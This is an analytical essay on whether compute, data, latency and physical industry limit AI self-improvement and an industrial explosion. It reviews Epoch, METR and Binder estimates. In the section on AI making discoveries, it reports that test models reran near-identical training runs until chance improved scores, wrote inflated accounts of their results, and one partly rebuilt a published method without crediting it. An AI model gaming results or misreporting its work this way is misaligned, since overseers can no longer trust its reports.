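Tasks also stop being useful as a model improves, so they get used up more like fuel than text does. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, and one person Barber and Denain consulted suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time. Developers therefore need a constant supply of harder tasks as models get better.

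Compute can make some training tasks. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a blog post, cites a system in which coding agents build practice environments for about $4 each. However, a researcher told Barber and Denain that many quickly generated copies of websites are too buggy to use. Even if a bad task is cheap to make, it wastes the compute spent training on it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that developers spend $2,400 of compute on each task over its lifetime, based on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, repeated in five training runs. Mechanize sells such tasks and so has a reason to favour expensive ones, but the arithmetic is reasonable.

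Expert feedback is harder to produce with compute. Models can already judge some work against written criteria, which is often easier than doing the work, but experts still have to write the criteria and notice when a model judges wrongly. Barber and Denain heard that finding experts is fairly easy, while managing them and checking their work is hard, partly because some have a chatbot do the work for them.

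With enough compute, an AI can make any number of attempts at a long project, but those attempts can't always be graded automatically. Many different programs pass the same tests, and the flaws in a poor design may appear only months later, when someone has to change it. Records of real projects contain some of the information needed for grading. Companies whose software people use all day are in a good position to collect these records, and the coding company Cursor can already build training tasks from its users' work.

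Robots need data about how objects move, slip and break. Simulators can generate a lot of it, but they are least reliable for contact and friction, which matter most for handling objects. A real robot collects one hour of experience per hour. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion seconds of video, or 2.8 billion hours. A thousand robots working around the clock would take more than 300 years to record that much, while a million would take about four months. Robots may need far less than that, but the supply of real experience depends on how many robots factories have built, and more chips would not increase it.

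### The latency limit

A training run also needs time, and beyond a certain point more chips cannot shorten it. A model has to finish each batch and adjust its parameters before it starts the next. Within a batch, the data passes through the model's layers in order and then back again. The run therefore takes at least

number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer.

Epoch's 2024 study estimated the delay at 120 microseconds per layer. Each layer does four matrix multiplications in sequence, and the data passes through it twice. At about 14 microseconds per multiplication, including communication between chips in the same server, that takes at least 110 microseconds, which Epoch rounded up. A developer using batches of 60 million tokens could then train a model of 700 trillion parameters on 14 quadrillion tokens in nine months. That is 233 million batches at a tenth of a second each,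 which is enough time for about 850 layers. The run would take 6 × 10³¹ operations. If the chips had to exchange data between servers, the delay per layer would rise to 400 microseconds and the largest possible run would shrink to 7 × 10³⁰ operations. Allowing for other uncertainties, Epoch put the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² operations.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, studied a three-month run in more detail. They found an absolute limit near 10³¹ operations, but above about 10²⁸, chips would start to sit idle while waiting for data. Specialised networks that already existed could raise that threshold to about 10³⁰.

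Both limits are well above the 2 × 10²⁹ operations projected for 2030. On Epoch's assumptions, a run of that size could in principle finish in about three weeks with the longer 400-microsecond delay.

Later research has mostly moved the limit further away by showing that batches can grow. A larger batch gives a more accurate adjustment, but with diminishing returns. In a standard model of training, a batch of the "critical" size makes half as much progress per step as an infinitely large one, so exceeding it can at most halve the number of steps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that puts the critical batch at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 820 trillion tokens, that is about 230 million, nearly four times what Epoch assumed, although the formula comes from much smaller runs. *Critical Batch Size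 Revisited* (2025) found that the critical size is near zero at the start of training, then rises quickly and levels off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them allowed a small model to be trained in 43 percent fewer steps.

Repeated text moves the limit closer because it favours small batches. Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. The best result would take 214 passes over the text and 22.6 years on 6,144 H100 chips. With eight times as many chips to speed up each step, training would still take six years. The total compute is about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, less than half a percent of the run projected for 2030, so time would constrain training far more than compute. Min rightly calls the example illustrative, since the largest dataset in the experiments was 3 billion tokens. Even so, it suggests that developers cannot make up for missing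 text just by buying more chips.

### Faster progress means shorter runs

It makes sense to lengthen a training run only until a later one would overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that limit at 8.6 months if algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. The figure is one year divided by the sum of the two continuous growth rates (1.10 and 0.30). If AI raised algorithmic progress to thirtyfold a year, the longest sensible run would be just over three months.

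Shorter training runs have a lower limit on total computation. If batch size stays fixed and the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, as Epoch assumed, the limit grows with the run's duration to the power 1.5. Cutting the duration from nine months to three lowers the limit about fivefold, from 7 × 10³⁰ operations to 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is still above the runs projected for 2030. If developers trained a new frontier model every month, the limit would be 2.6 × 10²⁹, barely above those projections.

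### Practice and experiments in real time

Training on long agent tasks may run into a time limit sooner. A model writes its tokens one after another, so at 100 tokens a second an attempt of 500,000 tokens takes 83 minutes. If the model has to finish each round of attempts before it learns from them, nine months allows about 4,700 rounds. Mechanize cites an Epoch finding that attempts are getting five times longer each year. After two more years at that rate, an attempt would take 35 hours and nine months would allow fewer than 200 rounds. Developers can reduce the delay by overlapping the rounds, grading parts of a task separately, or using chips that generate text faster.

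Waiting is harder to avoid in laboratory biology. Suppose an experiment on growing cells takes two weeks. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand ideas at once, but researchers can build on earlier results only 26 times a year. AI could reduce the number of rounds a project needs by choosing better experiments, or it could predict some results without an experiment. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures well, but it learned from a large database of structures that scientists had already measured.

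If a project spends nine months of every year waiting for experiments, doing all the other work instantly would make it only a third faster. Drug development is even slower. Epoch wrote in its 2025 report that any drug approved by 2030 was already in development, and it expects physical research to advance less than digital research by then. Regulators could shorten some of the wait by changing trial rules, but patients would still need time to respond to treatment.

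## Can AI research speed up without more chips?

Chips, power stations and satellites all take time to build, but software can be improved without new chips. If AI systems do the improving, each better system could help produce the next one sooner. Researchers call such rapid, accelerating progress a software intelligence explosion. It would be the fastest runaway scenario in AI, and an analyst who counted only chips and power would miss it.

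AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, discovered algorithms that shortened the training of language models by 1 percent, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). This early gain is small beside the overall trend. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) combines Epoch's growth rates for training compute (4.2-fold a year) and algorithms (threefold) into a nearly 13-fold yearly increase in "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for the efficiency of the software.

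Software has thus supplied a little over 40 percent of the growth, measured in doublings. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve 2.3 times as fast as before to keep AI progress at its recent pace.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues divide AI's effect on its own development into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, training data and the ways people use finished models. The chip technology loop covers the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories and mine the raw materials.

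| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% |

Davidson and colleagues call these percentages very rough. The estimates apply once AI has taken over all the work in a loop, and they don't account for regulation or other human obstacles. The estimated chance of acceleration rises to 75 percent for the first two loops together and 90 percent for all three.

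The loop with the shortest delay is therefore the least likely to keep accelerating. In one scenario Davidson and colleagues find plausible, a software explosion stalls after raising effective compute about a thousandfold, and further progress has to wait for better chips and new factories.

The three-month delay makes an explosion lasting hours or days, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in 2014, very unlikely. But the delay could shrink. Software that is twice as efficient lets a developer train the same model on the same chips in half the time, and some improvements to a finished model need no new training run.

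### Does each improvement come sooner than the last?

Software research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, but better software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Davidson and colleagues estimate r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down.

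The pace of improvement depends heavily on r. If AI does all the research and the first doubling takes three months, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes 19 months with an r of 1.2 and about six years with an r of 0.8. It takes eight months at the top of Davidson and colleagues' range for r and 4,500 years at the bottom.

Even the central estimate is hard to interpret, because it draws on a period when the number of researchers and the compute available to them were both growing. The calculation above assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research on the same chips, which is the assumption critics doubt most.

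### When experiments need chips

AI researchers test an idea by training models with and without it and comparing the results. If a laboratory gains researchers but no chips, it will have more ideas than it can test. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour and the compute used for experiments can replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu combine them with a standard formula from economics. If the two inputs have equal weight, the total research effort is

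R = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is compute and L is labour, both starting at 1. Now keep K at 1 and raise L to 100. If σ is 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, and R = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. If σ is 2, the inner exponent is ½, and R = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. A hundred times the labour therefore speeds up research twofold in one case and thirtyfold in the other.

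| Elasticity σ | Speed-up with 2 times the labour | Speed-up with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | none |

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, compute eventually limits the speed-up, but that limit may be high. An elasticity of 0.9 allows a speed-up of several hundred times. The limit also depends on the weight given to compute, and at σ = 0.5, lowering that weight from 50 percent to 10 percent raises the limit from twofold to tenfold.

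The extra AI researchers also need chips to run on. Suppose a developer moves half of its experimental compute to running AI researchers, and this raises research labour a hundredfold. If σ is 2, research still goes 29 times faster. If σ is 0.5, the loss of experimental compute cancels the entire gain.

To find out when growth becomes explosive, Whitfill and Wu assume that software quality A grows at a rate proportional to

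A^φ × R^λ.

The exponent φ measures whether ideas get easier or harder to find as software improves. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If σ is above 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which is equivalent to r being above 1. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu think a φ above 1 is implausible, because software would then have improved explosively even with a fixed number of human researchers. But their test is whether acceleration can continue indefinitely, so a laboratory that fails it could still become several times faster.

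### One data set, two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as wages and the price of compute changed. If a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a 2 percent rise in compute per employee, σ is 2.

This method gives an elasticity of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending, as would happen if compute could easily replace people. With this elasticity in the formula above, 100 times the labour would make research 35 times faster.

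But AI models also grew over those years, so testing an idea near the size of the latest model takes far more compute than it did in 2014. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than staff pay, and they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

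Statistical error cannot explain the gap between the two estimates. Two standard errors either side give a range of about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first and at most 0.7 for the second. The estimates differ because they rest on different definitions of an experiment.

The data are thin for either purpose. The regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company for one year (although the years listed for each company add up to only 25). Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Research compute is the weakest figure, since nobody outside the companies could observe it. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

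That shortcut weakens the second estimate most. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which the shortcut fixes at one third. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this amounts to assuming one of the two inputs never changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so its close fit to the data is no reason to trust it. The first estimate has better data but ignores the growth of models, which clearly affects how much compute an experiment needs.

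### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully or by running smaller ones. If a run a thousandth of the size of a frontier model reliably predicts how the full-size model will behave, a developer can run a thousand experiments with the compute of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI researchers will be no better than people at extrapolating from small runs. If AI researchers could extrapolate from runs a tenth of that size, they could run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. The assumption seems to me a real gap in the bottleneck argument, because predicting results is a skill that AI may get better at.

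Extrapolation has limits because some methods work well only in large models. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over older recurrent networks grows as models get bigger. Whitfill and Wu mention the reverse case, an algorithm that suits a small model such as GPT-2 but not GPT-4. If many past gains depended on training runs getting bigger, the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would slow down on a fixed stock of chips, however many researchers were looking for better algorithms.

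Two theoretical papers from 2026 identify more possible bottlenecks but do not measure them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute used for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback, as could a shortage of human labour if AI can do only part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on human labour. It treats research as many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. In its model, progress lowers the compute that AI needs for its tasks and shrinks the share of tasks left to people. The model leaves out experimental and training compute, so it does not settle whether AI research can speed up without more chips.

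An episode at OpenAI gives more direct evidence that compute is scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the chips allocated to training Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers working on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so they evidently had experiments waiting for chips. But the episode does not show how much those experiments were worth, and the elasticity depends on their value.

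### What agents did at OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of the figures developers published in 2026 measure activity, which is easier to count than progress. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a great deal. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

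OpenAI published a second report, *The jagged frontier*, in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises its results. In October, agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks changed during the year, so part of the improvement could come from researchers learning which tasks to give to agents.

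Doubling an AI agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch, an agent that succeeds 23 percent of the time saves an average of 11 minutes per task. One that succeeds 46 percent of the time saves 53 minutes, nearly five times as much.

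Agents' performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the harder coding tasks for running models. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they examined, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

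OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. Taken literally, six people with agents are worth ten without, so agents multiply each person's labour by 1.67. With equal weights and fixed compute, research would then go 1.25 times faster if σ is 0.5 and 1.31 times faster if σ is 2. The forecasts for these two elasticities differ greatly when labour increases a hundredfold, but they are almost impossible to tell apart at a multiplier of 1.67. Another year of observations at this level would hardly help to distinguish them, even with much better measurements.

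The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, the share of the company's AI research and development led by its Claude model rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the time people spend on it, and some of the ratings come from Claude.

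If Claude finished that 26 percent instantly and the rest took people as long as before, the work would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times faster. The same limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies to projects that wait for laboratory experiments. The actual effect could be smaller, since supervision takes time, or larger, since Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

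Choosing what to do next is harder to hand over to AI than coding. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in August.

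### Has progress become faster?

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, tried to measure the effect on progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

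Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When every developer's models are included, the estimate is 1.4.

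METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this a guess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The published graph also allows other readings. In dprkay's Shortform (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that the scores fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced a larger type of model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. In that case, part of the 1.9 comes from a one-time increase in model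 size.

Anthropic's view was slightly more cautious in public than in private. In August it wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the unpublished version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters for safety rules that depend on crossing a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

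A doubling of the pace is large, but it does not show that a software intelligence explosion is happening. Anthropic was also adding computing power during this time. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In a runaway scenario, each improvement also has to make the next one come sooner. A single change of pace cannot show whether that is happening, because progress can double in speed and then stay at the new speed.

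### Can AI make a discovery by itself?

Full automation would require AI to find new methods as well as to test and apply them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this at Epoch. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received a strong existing training method and tried to invent a better one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, or about 16 days on a server with eight chips. The benchmark was SDPO, a technique in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published it, and neither model had seen it.

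GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. People have to check everything that such an agent reports.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, partly rebuilt SDPO without mentioning it. So the models had difficulty both coming up with the idea and carrying it out once it was known.

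The test covers one discovery and sets a high standard, because Epoch compared the models with a successful paper, whereas most human attempts to beat a strong method fail and never become papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished papers, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the agents' answers. These results are compatible with faster progress at Anthropic, where people still choose the direction and catch the mistakes. They count against the idea that AI could already run the software loop alone, though Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

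### More agents from each chip

The supply of AI labour is growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the total computing power of its AI chips, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

This matters for the software loop because the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on that capacity, while the number of experiments depends more on raw compute. At 1.8-fold a year, the ratio between them would take about eight years to rise a hundredfold. Agents are also becoming more capable, which adds to effective labour, but Epoch's figure does not include this.

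The comparison is weaker evidence for a software explosion than it first appears. The number of agents a chip can run depends heavily on how fast it moves data in and out of memory, so new chips can run more agents without doing proportionally more arithmetic. Some of the gain may therefore come from better hardware, which developers have to buy. Epoch's figure also covers every use of agents, including use by customers, who compete with researchers for capacity.

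A developer can still get more compute without waiting for new factories by outbidding other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch. In principle, their combined compute could have grown three- to fivefold without any new chips.

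## How fast could an economy double if machines did all the work?

AI developers can outbid other users for chips only until they hold most of them. After that, growth requires more chip factories and power stations, along with the steel, copper and machinery that go into them. If AI and robots could do all the work in those industries, machines could build more machines without waiting for workers. Physical growth might then accelerate, which researchers call an industrial explosion.

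How fast such an economy could double depends on how quickly its equipment can produce more equipment. Much of the data needed to calculate this is in input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other, such as the aluminium in each dollar's worth of aircraft. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, recounts their history in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

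### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only materials and machines. Producing $1 of materials a year uses up 20 cents of materials and requires $2 worth of machines. Producing $1 of machines a year uses up 40 cents of materials and requires $1 worth of machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. Robots, which count as machines, do all the work, and nobody consumes anything.

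To make $100 of machines a year, this economy needs $50 of materials, of which $40 goes to the machine makers and $10 to the materials industry itself. Each industry needs $100 of machines, or $200 in all. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 add to the stock. The economy therefore grows at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year and doubles in 1.7 years.

That is its von Neumann growth rate. With any other mix of the two industries, one of them would produce more than the other could use. For a larger number of industries, the calculation looks for a list of outputs, x, that satisfies

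x = A x + D x + g B x,

where A gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, B the equipment it needs, D the yearly replacement of worn-out equipment, and g the growth rate.

Working hours have a large effect on growth. If the machines in the example ran twice as long each day, $100 worth could do the work of $200 worth. Replacing worn-out machines would take only $10 a year, and the economy would grow by 90 percent instead of 40 percent.

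### The account for 398 industries

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder solved this equation for 398 American industries, using tables for 2017. He assumed that AI and robots replace every worker and that no other technology changes. The table shows how the doubling time, in years, lengthens as he adds each cost.

| Costs included so far | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
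|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Tables for 15 other rich countries, with labour free and plants running as they do now, give doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years. (He sets aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data.)

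Replacing workers with robots costs little. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If the robot works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy doubles in 1.5 years with plants running day and night.

Construction delays matter more. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years. Since builders add materials gradually, the average wait between adding materials and opening the factory is about half the construction time. Binder allows six months for structures and one month for equipment. A two-year average wait for structures, which corresponds to four years of construction, would raise the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years before any other corrections.

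Consumption matters most, and depends on what people want rather than on how factories work. Binder uses a standard formula for the best balance between consuming now and growing:

growth rate = (maximum rate − ρ) / θ.

Here ρ measures impatience and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Setting ρ to 10 percent a year and θ to 1.5 reproduces his results. For example, a maximum rate of 0.95 becomes (0.95 − 0.10) / 1.5, or 0.57. Binder argues that rivalry could push countries to consume less than this formula implies. If one of two equal countries reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have twice the production after two years.

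### Metals, oil and electricity

Metals are a minor problem for the first few doublings. Copper miners now dig ore with about 0.5 percent copper, down from 2 percent in 1900. Binder estimates that miners supplying an economy five times as large would have to use 0.25 percent ore and twice as much equipment per ton. But mining is such a small part of the economy that poorer ores would lower the economy's growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

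Oil is much scarcer. People have already burned about half of the 3,100 billion barrels that producers could ever recover. Building an economy five times as large with present methods would take another 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because its power supply needs more equipment. With robot and computing costs included and plants running day and night, the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.4 with nuclear power and 1.5 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, even at the prices expected in 2030. Binder's main table allows for only a mild increase in energy costs, so it does not cover these cases. Adding his construction delays gives roughly 1.6 years for nuclear and 1.7 for solar, and his formula for consumption raises both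 to more than three years. The solar figure is still too optimistic, as Binder agreed when a reader raised the point, because four hours of batteries cannot supply a whole night.

### The chips inside the averages

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong suggested that advanced chips would limit growth first. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that ordering more could make up for long lead times. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a shortage might be hidden within a larger sector in his tables.

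That is a real weakness, because input-output tables count in dollars. They treat a lithography machine from ASML like any other machinery of the same price, although only ASML can make it. On the estimates given earlier, the world's stock of these machines will grow by about 26 percent a year later this decade, doubling every three years. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it assumes that domestic industries could make the chips and tools the country now imports.

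How much this matters depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a human brain. By that estimate, one H100 chip could replace eight or nine workers, since people work only about a quarter of the hours in a year. Matching the American workforce would take about 18 million chips, fewer than half the number the world should have by the end of 2026.

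But Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase is a rather mild test. If replacing each worker took a hundred times as much computing, replacing a dollar of yearly wages would take nearly $5 of data centre instead of 5 cents. Matching the American workforce would take 1.8 billion H100s. Even if additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would not have that many until about 2031.

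### Converting the economy we have

These growth rates apply to an economy already built for growth, in which machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent in the United States. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the conversion would take.

Binder starts with a simple case. Investors put a share s of today's output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything and grows at rate g. If a dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of equipment, the new sector matches the old economy after

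T = ln(1 + g × k / s) / g

years. With g at 0.6 and k at 3, this takes 4.5 years if s is 13 percent, which is about what Americans now invest in physical capital. If s is only 0.1 percent, it takes 12.5 years. Cutting investment 130-fold thus delays the result by just eight years, because the sector's own growth soon dwarfs what investors put in.

Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries, each limited by the equipment it already has, and keeps consumption at or above today's level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Of the industries that growth depends on, energy takes the longest to double because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment, so Binder uses it to measure the growth of the whole economy.

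With no construction delays and plants running day and night, energy output doubles in 2.4 years, quadruples in 3.8 and reaches eight times today's level in 4.9. If people reinvest half of output and new capacity takes an average of six months to start up, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With 30 percent reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because most of the surplus is in things like housing, which people need and which is of little use in building factories.

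### Leaner factories

In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow if it stopped using methods designed for human workers. He estimates a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of 4 to 8 months, assuming people consume none of the output. Accounting for consumption lengthens the doubling time to between 7 and 14 months.

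Removing what only people need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs, is the most secure saving and raises the growth rate from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Cheaper, less durable machines could also help. If the economy doubled every year, output would grow a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasted that long would be a negligible part of production for nearly all its life. But the AI model Claude produced the estimates of how much each kind of equipment could be simplified, and Binder says no measurements support them.

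Older production methods might also let the economy double faster. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but used less machinery per ton. That made it expensive when labour was expensive, but needing less machinery would be an advantage if robots were cheap. The von Neumann rate calculated from American tables has more than halved since 1947. Binder therefore let his model choose the best method from five years for each of 97 products. Combining this with the other savings gives rates of 1.7 to 1.8. However, comparing a 1947 product with a modern one is difficult, and he has less confidence in the figures for goods that have changed most.

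These gains cannot simply be added together, because delays matter more as equipment gets cheaper, as they did for solar panels. Part 3 cuts construction and start-up times to the fastest ever demonstrated and assumes no regulatory delays.

### Robots that get cheaper as they multiply

Binder holds technology constant, so the economy in his model settles at a constant growth rate. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, allows the rate to rise. Its scenario begins before robots are ready, when AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move to manual jobs, then round the result from 12 down to 10.

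A tenfold gain looks far too high. The factor of three rests on the assumption that AI could make the average firm as productive as the best. Binder cites government data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more from its inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread comes from things AI could plausibly change, such as management and research, so he allows a gain of little more than 10 percent. Workers also need machines and materials, and his figures imply that running every plant nonstop would only roughly double the output of existing equipment.

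For the next stage, in which robots replace manual workers, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. First, they use the fact that American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake), so factories need about two years to produce value equal to their own equipment. They take this as the doubling time, then shorten it to a year or less because AI could manage factories better. Their two-year starting point is slightly too slow because it is a payback time. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is 0.69 times as long, or 1.4 years before accounting for wear.

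The second method begins with a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year. The robot pays for itself in five months, but doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for construction time raises the doubling time to between one and two years. If AI also removes the cost of the engineers and managers who now help make robots, the doubling time falls to about one year. The two methods agree, but both rely on rough adjustments by a factor of two or three.

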